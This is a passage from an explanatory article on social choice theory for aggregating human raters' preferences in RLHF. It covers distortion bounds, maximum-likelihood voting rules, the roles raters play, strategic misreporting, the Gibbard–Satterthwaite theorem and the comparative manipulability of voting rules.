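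#### Staying near the starting model

In practice, training keeps the model close to its starting point. Gölz and colleagues represent this as a limit on how far the model can move, and compare each method's result with the best model within that limit. Nash learning still achieves a distortion of D(κ), however the developer samples the pairs, while the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially in κ.

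The construction uses three responses, a, b and c. Take κ = 10 and suppose that:

- 99.98% of raters value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0;
- 0.02% value b at 1 and the others at 0;
- c appears in almost every comparison, but the starting model almost never produces it and can't move far enough to do so.

Both a and b nearly always lose to c. But b wins slightly more often, about 25 times in 100,000 compared with 22 for a, because its few supporters choose it almost every time. The reward model therefore scores b above a. Since the model can't reach c, training moves it to b, whose average utility is 0.0002. Moving to a would have given 0.1, 500 times as much.

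Nash learning avoids this because it compares the model with every alternative within the limit. Most raters prefer a to b, so a model that answers b would lose to one that answers a.

The example requires a huge mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those that the starting model produces. Developers can avoid this mismatch by sampling the compared responses from the starting model, and Gölz and colleagues leave RLHF's distortion in that case as an open question. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Nika Haghtalab, who also worked on the original result, focuses on the same mismatch. It revisits the exponential result with a version of RLHF that clips the rewards, and describes RLHF in its subtitle as "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential bound is a poor estimate of how much ordinary RLHF loses, though it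 is a good reason to check where comparisons come from.

RLHF's distortion can also be unlimited at any κ if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in a pair independently and instead, for example, matches strong responses with each other. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' comparisons, fits the same Bradley–Terry model and deliberately samples new and highly ranked models more often.

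#### Asking for more than one comparison

If the aim is high average utility, collecting different data from raters may help more than changing the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues describe several such results. One comparison per rater can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the distribution of preference types. Asking raters for the best of three responses can also work, and the time they take to answer gives some information about how strong their preferences are.

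With that information, a developer can pursue aims other than maximizing average utility. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the raters 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but a developer who multiplies utilities instead of adding them, a standard called *Nash welfare*, would choose the first.

A model with some information about its users can sometimes avoid the choice. With the first set of utilities, giving each rater their favourite colour produces a total of 5, more than any single colour can. Brodkey and colleagues train one model that adapts its responses to the groups a user belongs to, even if the groups overlap, and prove that it approaches a distortion of at most D(κ) within every group. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The distortion in the worst-served group averaged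 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Rating four coffees is very different from judging open-ended text, and the method only works if the groups that matter are known in advance.

### When there is one correct answer

So far, raters have disagreed because they want different things. Sometimes they disagree because some of them are wrong about a question that has a right answer, such as which summary has the fewest errors. The best rule is then the one most likely to find that answer, and the choice of rule depends on how raters make mistakes. An *error model* describes these mistakes by giving the probability of each possible ranking when a particular answer is correct. The *maximum-likelihood estimate* is the answer that makes the submitted rankings most probable.

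#### Errors on pairs

Suppose the three colours stand for three summaries with a true order of quality, all six orders are equally likely at the outset, and each rater judges each pair correctly with probability p. Each pair on which a rater disagrees with a possible order multiplies that order's probability by x = (1 − p)/p. When p is above one half, x is below 1, so the Kemeny ranking (blue, red, green), which has the fewest disagreements at 4, is the most likely order, as Grossi proves.

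The top of the most likely ranking isn't always the summary most likely to be best. Two possible orders put each summary first, so the developer has to add their probabilities:

- blue: x⁴ + x⁹
- red: x⁵ + x⁶
- green: x¹⁰ + x¹¹

Dividing each by the total gives:

| Raters' accuracy on each pair | Blue is best | Red is best | Green is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40% | 44% | 16% |
| 65% | 55% | 43% | 2% |
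| 80% | 76% | 24% | under 0.1% |

Blue is the better guess if raters are right more than about 59% of the time; otherwise, red is. Both of the orders that put red first are fairly likely. Of the two that put blue first, one is very likely, but the other contradicts all five raters about red and green. When raters are almost guessing, the two orders with red first are together more likely than the two with blue first.

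This agrees with a general result by H. Peyton Young, which *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) summarises. When the noise is high enough, the Borda winner is the option most likely to be best, even though the Kemeny ranking is still the most likely order.

#### Errors about the winner

In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer 2012, first published in 2005), Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm reverse Young's question. They start with a voting rule and ask whether any error model makes it the best estimator. Every rule qualifies unless votes must be independent given the correct outcome. Under that requirement, only some common rules qualify, and a rule can qualify for finding the winner but not the ranking, or the reverse.

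Borda picks the response most likely to be correct under some assumptions about rater error. Suppose each rater independently ranks the correct one of three responses first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and last with probability 1/7, and orders the other two at random. The probability doubles with each higher place, so each Borda point doubles the likelihood that a response is correct. Red has 7 points and blue has 6, so red is twice as likely as blue to be correct.

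Plurality is the best estimator under a different model. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) describes a model in which each voter names one candidate and is more likely to name the correct one than any particular wrong one. Three of the five raters name blue, so blue is the best guess under this model.

If votes are independent given the winner, the likelihood for two groups of raters is the product of the likelihoods for each group, so a response that is the most likely winner in both groups must also be the most likely winner when the developer pools them. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) explains that, among rules that treat options alike and satisfy a continuity condition, only those that award points by place guarantee this. None of these points rules always selects the Condorcet winner, so no Condorcet-consistent rule of this kind is a maximum-likelihood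 estimator of the winner.

This is consistent with the table above, where blue was often the best guess. The votes there were independent given the whole true ranking, but not necessarily given only the winner, because the rest of the ranking is still uncertain. Kemeny is also still justified as an estimator of the ranking.

A developer can partly test which error model applies by giving raters some questions with known answers. If the raters judge pairs correctly 80% of the time and their errors look independent, the pairwise model supports blue. Independence is harder to achieve, especially when the raters are language models, which tend to make the same mistakes. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) notes that some rules are best only under contrived error models, and that even under a reasonable one, a small group of colluding voters can drastically change the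 outcome.

### What the raters are there to do

Whether a developer should satisfy raters or learn from them depends on why the developer asked them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

- *Extension*: raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider.
- *Evidence*: raters supply independent information, either about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers.
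- *Authority*: raters have some right to decide how the model behaves, because they represent the people it affects.

OpenAI's InstructGPT project is Coyne's main example of extension. Its researchers stated that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them. The correct answer in this case is what the designers would have said, so disagreement among raters is error. The majority's complaint and the minority's strength of feeling matter little, because the designers can overrule any rater. They can also label a sample themselves, measure the raters' errors and choose an estimator suited to those errors.

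The same approach applies to evidence about facts, except that the designers may not know the answers and should look for raters with expertise. But when the evidence is about a community's views, the developer wants to learn how people are divided, for example that 60% find a joke acceptable and 40% find it offensive. Coyne therefore recommends recording the share on each side instead of a single majority label. Majority labelling helps to find the Condorcet winner but discards these shares.

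The case for the Condorcet winner is strongest when raters have authority. Coyne treats majority rule as the default way to settle disagreements among such raters, and notes that people often accept it as binding even when they lose. But majority rule is appealing partly because those who lose one vote can win another. A language model answers millions of prompts, and if the same 40% of raters are outvoted on every contested one, they have a serious complaint. One way to address it is to give minorities a proportional share of the model's responses.

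Democratic authority also requires raters who represent the affected population. Suppose a developer hires whoever is available, removes those who disagree with the company and then trains toward the majority's choice. That choice is the Condorcet winner among the remaining raters, but it has no democratic authority. Coyne warns that a developer who presents such a process as the public's decision can appear to hand over responsibility that it has kept.

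One model can need raters in all three roles. Coyne's main recommendation is to split rating into separate dimensions and design the process for each. Raters could act as expert witnesses when they check a medical answer for factual errors, as stand-ins for the designers when they judge whether it follows the company's style guide, and as representatives of the public when they decide how frankly it should discuss assisted dying. The fact that a majority chose the Condorcet winner gives the developer a reason to want it only in the last role.

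## How does a rater manipulate a rule, and can any rule prevent it?

Condorcet consistency applies only to the rankings that raters submit, and raters who expect an honest ranking to get them only their second choice may submit a different one. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, worry that such strategic voting distorts the results and burdens voters, who have to work out what everyone else will do as well as what they themselves prefer.

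### Eleven raters

Suppose eleven raters compare three responses:

- four rank A, B, C;
- five rank B, A, C;
- two rank C, A, B.

A beats B by 6 to 5 and C by 9 to 2, so A is the Condorcet winner. A also wins the Borda count, with 15 points to B's 14 and C's 4. Under instant-runoff voting, C is eliminated first, its two votes pass to A, and A beats B by 6 to 5.

The five B supporters can't change A's win over B, because all five already rank B above A. But they can bury A by submitting B, C, A. Each rater who does this takes a point from A, gives it to C, and moves one vote from A to C in the contest between those two.

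| Raters who bury A | Borda counts (A, B, C) | A against C | Borda | Black's rule | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15, 14, 4 | 9–2 | A | A | A |
| 1 | 14, 14, 5 | 8–3 | A and B tie | A | A |
| 2 | 13, 14, 6 | 7–4 | B | A | A |
| 3 | 12, 14, 7 | 6–5 | B | A | A |
| 4 | 11, 14, 8 | 5–6 | B | B | A and B tie |
| 5 | 10, 14, 9 | 4–7 | B | B | B |

Two raters are enough for manipulation to be possible under Borda's rule. The French Academy of Sciences tried the rule and gave it up because of this weakness. According to Grossi, Borda answered the criticism by saying, "My scheme is intended for only honest men."

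Black's rule selects A as long as A is the Condorcet winner. The fourth misreport gives C a majority over A and creates a cycle, so the rule falls back on the Borda count and B wins. Under maximin, B's weakest support is always the 5 raters who prefer it to A. A's weakest support starts at 6 and falls to 5 with the fourth misreport and 4 with the fifth, so A and B tie after four misreports and B wins only after all five. Kemeny, ranked pairs and Schulze also tie after four and select B after five.

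Simple burying fails under Baldwin's rule. Even if all five raters bury A, C still has the lowest Borda count and is eliminated first, and A then beats B. But the five can succeed if three submit B, C, A and two submit C, B, A. The Borda counts are then 10 for A, 12 for B and 11 for C, so A is eliminated and B beats C by 7 to 4.

Under instant-runoff voting, these five B supporters can't make B win by misreporting their rankings. B can't beat A in a final round, so A would have to be eliminated first. That would require B and C to have at least five first places each, but they have only seven between them because the B supporters can't change A's four. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, gives a general condition that rules out manipulation. When the list is narrowed to one response and any set of its rivals, that response must have more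 than an equal share of the first places. A meets this condition, with 4 of 11 against both rivals, 6 of 11 against B and 9 of 11 against C. When such a response exists, instant-runoff voting selects it and no group of raters can manipulate the result.

Burying also works when raters compare only two responses at a time. Each B supporter then lies in one comparison, choosing C over A.

#### The maximal lottery

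A maximal lottery gives A probability 1 if everyone is honest. If all five B supporters bury A, then A beats B by 1, B beats C by 7 and C beats A by 3. The earlier formula for three-way cycles then gives A probability 7/11, B 3/11 and C 1/11.

The manipulators now have a 27% chance of getting their favourite and a 9% chance of getting the response they like least. Whether they gain depends on how much they value A. If B is worth 1 to them, C is worth 0 and A is worth v, they get v by ranking honestly and an average of 3/11 + 7v/11 by burying A. Burying is better for them if v is below 3/4, so it helps raters who find A only halfway between B and C, but not those who find it almost as good as B.

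### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that no reasonable rule of the ordinary kind avoids the problem. Suppose that:

- the rule selects exactly one winner, without using chance;
- raters may submit any ranking;
- at least three responses can win;
- no rater can ever gain by misreporting.

Then the rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed rater always gets their favourite among the responses that can win.

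Grossi proves the theorem in much the same way as Arrow's theorem. Suppose one rater changes their ranking, and this changes the winner from x to z. Under a strategyproof rule, the old ranking must have placed x above z, or a rater who held it could get a better result by submitting the new one. Likewise, the new ranking must place z above x, or a rater who held it could get a better result by submitting the old one. A winner can therefore lose only if some rater moves the new winner above it.

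So if x wins in one profile, y can't win in any other where each rater orders x and y as they did in the first. If it did, we could move x and y to the top of every ranking in both profiles, keeping their order, and arrange the other responses identically below them. Nobody has moved anything above the winner of either profile, so x should still win the first and y the second. But the two profiles are now identical, so they must have the same winner.

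Next, call a group of raters *blocking* if a response can never win when every member prefers the same other response to it. All the raters together form a blocking group. Suppose G and H are both blocking, and consider a profile in which three responses come above all the others:

| Raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| In both G and H | x, y, z |
| Only in H | y, z, x |
| Only in G | z, x, y |
| In neither | z, y, x |

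Everyone in G prefers x to y, so y can't win. Everyone in H prefers y to z, so z can't win. So x wins, even though only the raters in both groups prefer it to z. Those raters alone can therefore keep z from winning, and the proof extends this to every pair of responses. It also shows that whenever we split the raters into two groups, one of them is blocking. As in the proof of Arrow's theorem, repeatedly taking the overlap of blocking groups then leaves a single rater, who is a dictator.

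As a result, every Condorcet-consistent rule that always names one winner is manipulable, because a majority can outvote any would-be dictator. Instant-runoff voting is also manipulable, despite its success with the eleven raters. In the earlier profile where it eliminated the Condorcet winner, two raters ranked red, green, blue, two ranked blue, green, red, and one ranked green, red, blue. Red won. If one of the blue supporters falsely ranks green first, blue is eliminated first and green beats red by 3 to 2, which that rater prefers to a win for red.

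In this case, the misreport makes the Condorcet winner win. The same thing happened in the Roman Senate vote on the freedmen described earlier. Acquittal would have won a plurality vote if every senator had voted sincerely, but those who wanted the death penalty voted for banishment instead, and banishment won.

Asking for scores instead of rankings doesn't help prevent manipulation. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that if a strategyproof rule almost always produces a clear winner, it can depend only on how voters order the options. If the rule used scores, a voter whose honest scores for two options were 8 and 7 would have reason to report 10 and 1.

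With only two responses, simple majority is strategyproof. A developer can't extend this guarantee to larger sets by showing raters two responses at a time and pooling their answers, because the pooled answers are still used to choose among all the responses.

### Using chance

The theorem assumes that the rule makes no random choices, so one way out is to let it make some. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, worked out how much this helps. He called a rule strategyproof if no misreport could raise a voter's expected utility, whatever utilities lay behind their ranking. Two of his examples show what is possible:

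- *Random dictatorship*: draw one ballot at random and select its first choice.
- *Random pair*: draw two options at random and select whichever of them the majority prefers.

Nobody gains by lying under either rule. In a random dictatorship, a rater's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it alone decides the outcome. Under the random-pair rule, a lie about two responses matters only if that pair is drawn, and then it can only help the response the rater likes less.

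For the eleven raters, random dictatorship selects A with probability 4/11, B with 5/11 and C with 2/11, so B is more likely to win than A, the Condorcet winner. The random-pair rule selects A two times in three and B the rest of the time, but it becomes less likely to select the Condorcet winner as the number of responses grows. With 100 responses, the Condorcet winner is in the chosen pair only 2% of the time.

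Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule of this type is a random mixture of rules in which only one voter has any influence and rules in which only two fixed options can ever win. If the rule must also never select an option when everyone prefers another, only random dictatorship remains, though some voters may be more likely to be drawn than others.

In *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, Brandt, Lederer and Romen conclude from Gibbard's theorem that no such mixture can always select the Condorcet winner. A mixture selects it with certainty only if every rule in the mixture does. A rule restricted to two responses fails whenever a third is the Condorcet winner, and a rule that depends on only one rater fails when the others agree on a different response. The maximal lottery always selects the Condorcet winner, so it can't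 be strategyproof.

Random dictatorship is much fairer than a fixed dictatorship if every rater has the same chance of being drawn. A language model can imitate it by producing each response in proportion to the number of raters who rank it first. Its main drawback is that it ignores compromises. Suppose three raters each value a different favourite at 1, the same second choice at 0.9, and everything else at 0. Random dictatorship gives each rater an average of 1/3, while the compromise would give each of them 0.9. Gibbard showed that a rule that avoids such losses and can't be manipulated must be a fixed dictatorship.

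*Random dictatorship* works only if each rater has one favourite, but raters often find two responses equally good. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension to rankings with ties is both strategyproof and efficient, even under a much weaker standard of strategyproofness.

### Restricting the rankings

The theorem also assumes that raters may submit any ranking. Sometimes, though, the options have a natural order, and people like an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*. Preferences about answer length are plausibly an example.

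Suppose seven raters want answers of 50, 100, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words. The developer asks each for a number and takes the median, 200. The rater who wants 300 can't raise the median by naming a larger number, because their number is already above it. Naming one below 200 would move the result further away. If the developer instead took the average, which is about 236, the same rater could raise it to 300 by claiming to want 750 words.

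Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's top choice is the Condorcet winner. So under these conditions, a rule can be strategyproof and select the Condorcet winner.

The eleven raters' honest rankings are single-peaked with A between B and C, because nobody ranks A last. The misreport B, C, A breaks this pattern. A developer could stop the burying by rejecting any ballot that ranked A last, but would have to know beforehand that no rater would honestly rank A last.

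Dasgupta and Maskin think such knowledge is plausible when citizens choose how much of a public good to buy, but less so in a presidential election. Most responses are more like presidential candidates, because they differ in accuracy, tone and detail as well as length, and can't be ordered along a single line that fits every rater's preferences.

### When a Condorcet winner always exists

A weaker restriction would be enough if the submitted rankings always had a Condorcet winner. Campbell and Kelly (2003), in *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, study rules under these conditions:

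- the number of voters is odd and greater than one;
- there is a finite list of at least three options, and each of them wins in some permitted profile;
- no voter ranks two options as equal;
- the permitted profiles are all those with a Condorcet winner, and both the honest and the submitted rankings must form a permitted profile.

If voters' rankings always produce a Condorcet winner, selecting that winner is strategyproof, and groups of voters cannot manipulate the choice either. Every other strategyproof rule is then a dictatorship.

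A group of raters can't lie to replace the honest Condorcet winner with another Condorcet winner they all prefer. Suppose x is the honest Condorcet winner and every member of the group prefers y to x. Their honest rankings already count for y against x, and x still wins that contest. Lying can't add to y's support, so x still beats y, and y can't be the Condorcet winner of the submitted rankings. In the eleven-rater profile, the five raters who prefer B to A already rank it higher, and B still loses to A by 6 to 5.

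The uniqueness result needs an odd number of voters. With two voters, a Condorcet winner exists only if they share a favourite, so neither can report a different favourite without leaving the permitted profiles. Campbell and Kelly point out that always selecting the first voter's second choice is then strategyproof, though not sensible. Campbell and Kelly (2016), in *Correction to "A Strategy-proofness Characterization of Majority Rule"*, repaired an error in the original proof and confirmed that the claim fails for even numbers. A later version covers both odd and even numbers by also requiring the rule to treat voters alike and options alike. Powers and Wells (2023), in *Another strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, settled the remaining case, with three options and a number of voters divisible by four.

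#### Misreports that create a cycle

The guarantee no longer holds if raters can submit rankings that have no Condorcet winner. When four B supporters bury A, B still loses to A, as the proof requires. But A now loses to C, and C loses to B, so the rule has to choose a winner from a cycle, and Black's rule chooses B.

A single rater can do this too. Suppose three of the five B supporters truly rank B, C, A, and the other raters' rankings stay the same. A is still the honest Condorcet winner, but now beats C by only 6 to 5. If one of the other two B supporters buries A, then C beats A by 6 to 5, and Black's rule again selects B.

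Changing how the rule breaks cycles can't remove every opportunity to manipulate it. Campbell and Kelly report that if a rule always selects a single winner, and selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, then in some profile with a Condorcet winner, some voter can gain by misreporting their ranking.

Raters with something to gain can create a cycle even when their honest rankings have a Condorcet winner, so evidence that such winners are common gives limited protection against manipulation. Dasgupta and Maskin say that actual elections nearly always have a Condorcet winner, and cite a study of American Psychological Association presidential elections that found almost no sign of cycles. This makes it likely that raters' honest rankings have one too.

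Dasgupta and Maskin propose drawing a winner at random from the Smith set when there is no Condorcet winner. After four or five B supporters bury A, the set contains all three responses, so each has a one-in-three chance of winning. They prove that this rule resists manipulation, including by groups, if honest preferences come from a set of rankings that can't form a cycle. But their definition of manipulation assumes that any chance of a worse result deters a manipulator. Gibbard's definition uses expected utility instead. Under that definition, the B supporters would still gain by burying A if they valued A less than half as much as B and placed no value on C.

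### Hard calculations and missing information

Even if profitable lies always exist, they may be hard to find. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) note in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* that finding a successful manipulation is *NP-hard* for many voting rules. No known method solves every large case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

With few responses, however, a rater can try every possible ranking. There are 6 rankings of three responses, 24 of four and 362,880 of nine, the most that raters ranked at once in the OpenAI procedure mentioned earlier. A computer can check all of these quickly. It can also check the options of a group of raters, because only the number of members who submit each ranking affects the result. Five raters have 252 ways to divide themselves among the six rankings of three responses, and a hundred raters have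 about 97 million.

With twenty responses, there are 2.4 quintillion possible rankings, too many to try realistically. But NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and a manipulator only needs to solve the one at hand. Often a simple tactic is enough. Under Borda, a single rater who wants to help one response can rank it first and the others from weakest to strongest, which gives the strongest rivals the fewest points. The B supporters didn't need a search to find burying either.

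Lack of information is a better defence. The definition of strategyproofness assumes that a manipulator knows every other ballot. Grossi considers this assumption unrealistic in general but reasonable for small committees or when good opinion polls exist. Berker and colleagues point out that, for many rules, a voter can't be sure a lie is safe without knowing a large share of the other votes.

*Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (Aziz and Lam, 2021) considers a voter who knows only the possible outcomes of each ballot they could cast. A rule is *not obviously manipulable* if no profitable lie improves either the best or the worst of those outcomes. With at least three voters, Borda, instant-runoff voting and every Condorcet-consistent rule meet this condition.

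Some rules fail this test when the panel is small. Suppose nine raters each strike out two of twenty responses, and the response with the fewest strikes wins. With only eighteen strikes, at least two responses receive none, and a fixed order breaks the tie. The last response in that order can never win, so a rater may do better to strike out a tolerable response that is first in the order than a terrible one that is last. With ten or more raters, the rule passes the test.

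Passing the test is weak evidence that a rule resists manipulation, because plurality also passes, and Aziz and Lam describe plurality as one of the rules people generally consider easiest to manipulate. A rater who knows that A is B's main rival already knows far more than the test assumes.

Manipulation can also backfire when raters don't anticipate that others will do the same. Suppose all five B supporters bury A by submitting B, C, A, and the four A supporters bury B by submitting A, C, B. C now beats A by 7 to 4 and B by 6 to 5, so every Condorcet-consistent rule selects C. C also wins the Borda count, with 13 points to 10 each for A and B, even though nine of the eleven raters honestly rank it last. Instant-runoff voting still selects A.

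## Which rules are hardest to manipulate?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out a perfect defence against misreporting, but some rules may still be much harder to manipulate than others. Two 2026 papers compare them and disagree about the Borda count. Durand finds that groups can manipulate it more easily than almost any other common rule. Berker and colleagues measure how much a single dishonest ballot is worth. They prove that no rule that treats raters alike and allows any response to win can guarantee a lower value than Borda for every number of raters.

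### How often a group can succeed

Durand counts a profile as manipulable if some group of raters could misreport their rankings and get a winner they all prefer to the one honest rankings would produce. The group can be any size, and its members know everyone's ranking.

If every rater draws a ranking at random, the probability that a rule is manipulable approaches 1 for most standard rules as the number of raters grows, so this model doesn't show which of them are harder to manipulate. Durand therefore uses a model in which each rater holds the same shared ranking with probability θ and otherwise draws one at random from all possible rankings. Every rule then has a threshold value of θ. With many raters, manipulation is almost always possible below the threshold and almost never possible above it.

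| Rule | Threshold for m responses | Five responses | Nine responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximin, ranked pairs, Schulze | 1/7 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Kemeny, Baldwin, Nanson | (m − 2)/(4m − 5) | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Plurality | (m − 2)/(3m − 2) | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Copeland, Black | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Borda | (m − 2)/(m + 1) | 0.50 | 0.70 |

(With three or four responses, Copeland's threshold depends on how it breaks ties.)

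#### Where the thresholds come from

In an example with five responses and θ = 0.22, about 22% of raters in a large electorate rank the responses A, B, C, D, E, and the other 78% are spread evenly over all the rankings. A is the Condorcet winner and beats each rival 61% to 39%. The 39% who prefer B to A try to elect B by ranking B first and A last.

As in the last section, A still beats B but loses support against C. Only raters who honestly prefer A to both B and C still rank A above C. These are everyone with the common ranking (22%) and a third of the rest (26%), or 48% in total. So C now beats A, as do D and E, while B beats all three by 74% to 26%. The submitted rankings therefore have no Condorcet winner.

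The rules respond to this cycle differently:

- Borda selects B, which now averages 2.61 points per rater to A's 2.05. With honest rankings, A led by 2.44 to 2.22.
- Black's rule falls back on the Borda count, so it also selects B.
- Copeland selects B if the group arranges its ballots so that C, D and E beat one another in a circle. B then has three wins, C, D and E have two each, and A has one.
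- Kemeny keeps A. Ranking A last would overrule its majority over B, a margin of 22 percentage points. Ranking it first overrules three majorities of 4 points each, which costs only 12.
- Maximin keeps A, whose weakest support is 48%, compared with 39% for B. Ranked pairs and Schulze also keep A.

If θ is 0.18 instead, Kemeny's comparison becomes 18 points against 28, and B can win. Under maximin, B can win only if A's support against C is lower than B's support against A. This requires θ + (1 − θ)/3 < (1 − θ)/2, which means θ must be below 1/7.

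Instant-runoff voting has a threshold of zero because, in a large electorate, A meets the condition from the last section that rules out manipulation. When k responses remain, A has the votes of everyone with the common ranking and 1/k of the rest, which is more than an equal share whenever θ is above zero. The group can't reduce that share while B remains, because every rater whose vote counts for A at that point prefers A to B.

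#### The limit for Condorcet-consistent rules

The burying did not change A's win over B, and it would have failed completely if A had also kept its majorities over C, D and E. In *Can a Condorcet Rule Have a Low Coalitional Manipulability?*, Durand, Mathieu and Noirie call a response a *resistant Condorcet winner* if, for any two rivals, more than half the raters prefer it to both.

Suppose A is such a response and a group tries to elect B. For any rival C, more than half the raters prefer A to both B and C. None of them would join the group, because they prefer A to B, so A still beats C in the submitted rankings. A therefore remains the Condorcet winner, and every Condorcet-consistent rule selects it.

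In Durand's model, the share of raters who prefer A to both of two rivals is θ + (1 − θ)/3. This is a majority when θ is above 1/4, so no Condorcet-consistent rule can have a threshold above 1/4. Copeland and Black reach this limit, so by this measure no Condorcet-consistent rule is easier to manipulate. The limit doesn't apply to Borda, whose threshold keeps rising with the number of responses because each additional response lets a rater rank A and B further apart.

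### The test on real votes

Modeling voters' rankings as a common ranking plus random noise is crude. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025) applies this model to three voting rules and compares it with the Ising model in physics, which gets the microscopic details of magnets wrong but explains how they change phase. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how well the model's thresholds predict what happens with real preferences.

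Durand tested them on two datasets:

- *Netflix*: 11,215 profiles derived from 2,243 sets of film ratings, with 3 to 11 films and 1,000 to 91,880 users each.
- *FairVote*: 10,044 profiles derived from 162 political elections, with 3 to 11 candidates and 1,560 to 299,107 voters each.

Many users gave two films the same rating, and many voters ranked only some of the candidates. Durand broke the ties and completed the partial rankings at random, several times for each original, so there are more profiles than originals.

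On the Netflix data, groups could manipulate instant-runoff voting in fewer than 12% of profiles, whatever the number of films. They could manipulate most other rules far more often. Over 99% of the profiles in each dataset have a Condorcet winner, but only 7% of the Netflix profiles and 41% of the FairVote profiles have a resistant Condorcet winner, which prevents manipulation of any Condorcet-consistent rule. Such a rule could therefore be manipulable in up to 93% of the Netflix profiles and 59% of the FairVote profiles, and Black's rule comes close to both limits.

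Rules with the same threshold also had similar rates. Maximin, ranked pairs and Schulze differed from one another by less than half a percentage point in both datasets, as did Kemeny, Baldwin and Nanson. For five candidates, the thresholds put the rules in nearly the right order. The main exceptions were Bucklin and Coombs, two less common rules. The order was much the same in both datasets even though the rates were far lower in FairVote, so the model is better at predicting the order of the rules than their rates.

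#### What the rates leave out

These rates count the profiles in which a successful lie exists, but they don't measure how often people would find one and carry it out. In the example above, the group that buries A makes up 39% of the electorate. To succeed under Copeland, a little over half of the group has to submit one ranking while the rest divide evenly among three others, which strangers are unlikely to manage without an organiser.

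Durand and colleagues reply that the possibility of manipulation does harm even if nobody acts on it. After the first round of the 2002 French presidential election, left-wing voters discovered that they could probably have kept the main right-wing candidate from winning by agreeing to support the main left-wing one. Voters who learn this may regret having voted sincerely and doubt the result. That is a good reason to care about these rates in a public election, but a weaker one for a developer, whose raters seldom learn how their rankings affected the model.

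The order of the rules can also change with the model's assumptions. *Manipulable outcomes within the class of scoring voting rules* (Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy, 2020) uses a different random model, in which every division of a large electorate among the possible rankings is equally likely. With four or five options, groups could manipulate plurality and Borda much more often than *antiplurality*, which selects the option with the fewest last places. Durand's model instead gives antiplurality the worst possible threshold, 1. The real votes support Durand here, since groups could manipulate antiplurality in nearly all the profiles in both datasets.

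One way to compare two rules without making assumptions about the electorate is to check every profile, and call one rule more manipulable only if it is manipulable wherever the other is. Teplova and Ianovski (2022), in *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda*, applied this test to manipulation by a single voter. With three or more voters, it gave no order among the rules they studied, which range from plurality to Borda. In some profiles a single voter can manipulate plurality but not Borda, and in others Borda but not plurality. Any overall verdict on these two rules therefore has to give some profiles more weight than others.

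### What one lie is worth

Berker and colleagues also avoid assumptions about the electorate, but they look at the worst profile instead of comparing all of them. They ask how many added copies of a rater's honest ballot would help that rater as much as the best lie. A rule's *manipulation leverage* is the smallest number of copies that is enough in every profile. If the leverage is 2, no rater can gain more by lying than by adding two raters who honestly report the same preferences.

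Their example has four responses. With 41 raters, it looks like this:

| Raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 (Alice) | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | D, A, B, C |
| 10 | B, C, D, A |
| 10 | C, D, A, B |
| 19 | D, C, B, A |

Under Borda, D wins with 90 points to C's 89. Instant-runoff voting eliminates A and then C, and D beats B by 30 to 11. So Alice gets her last choice under both rules. If she submits C, A, B, D instead, C wins under both. Under Borda, C now has 91 points to D's 90. Under instant-runoff voting, her vote puts C ahead of B, so B is eliminated instead of C, and C beats D by 21 to 20.

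Suppose Alice tells the truth but brings friends who agree with her. Under Borda, each friend adds one point to C and none to D, so one friend produces a tie and two make C win. Under instant-runoff voting, eight friends don't change the result, because A still has the fewest first-place votes. With more than nine friends, A overtakes B and C, which are tied with ten first-place votes each. If the rule breaks this tie by eliminating C, D keeps winning until A has a majority. Alice needs 40 friends to be sure of doing as well as she did with one lie.

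(C is the Condorcet winner in this profile, so Alice's lie corrects both rules. Leverage measures how powerful a lie is, regardless of whether the result is better or worse for everyone else.)

#### Borda's bound

Borda's leverage is m − 2 for m responses, however many raters there are. Suppose a rater makes x win by lying, and let y be any response the rater likes less than x. The rater's honest ballot already puts x at least one point ahead of y, and no ballot can put x more than m − 1 points ahead, so the lie improves x's position against y by at most m − 2 points. Each extra copy of the honest ballot improves it by at least one point, so m − 2 copies are enough to match the lie. Ties aside, no response the rater likes less than x can then win.

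#### Condorcet-consistent rules

With n raters, every Condorcet-consistent rule has a leverage of at least (n − 1)/2 and at most n − 1. The upper bound holds because n − 1 copies of a rater's ranking give that rater's favourite a majority of first places.

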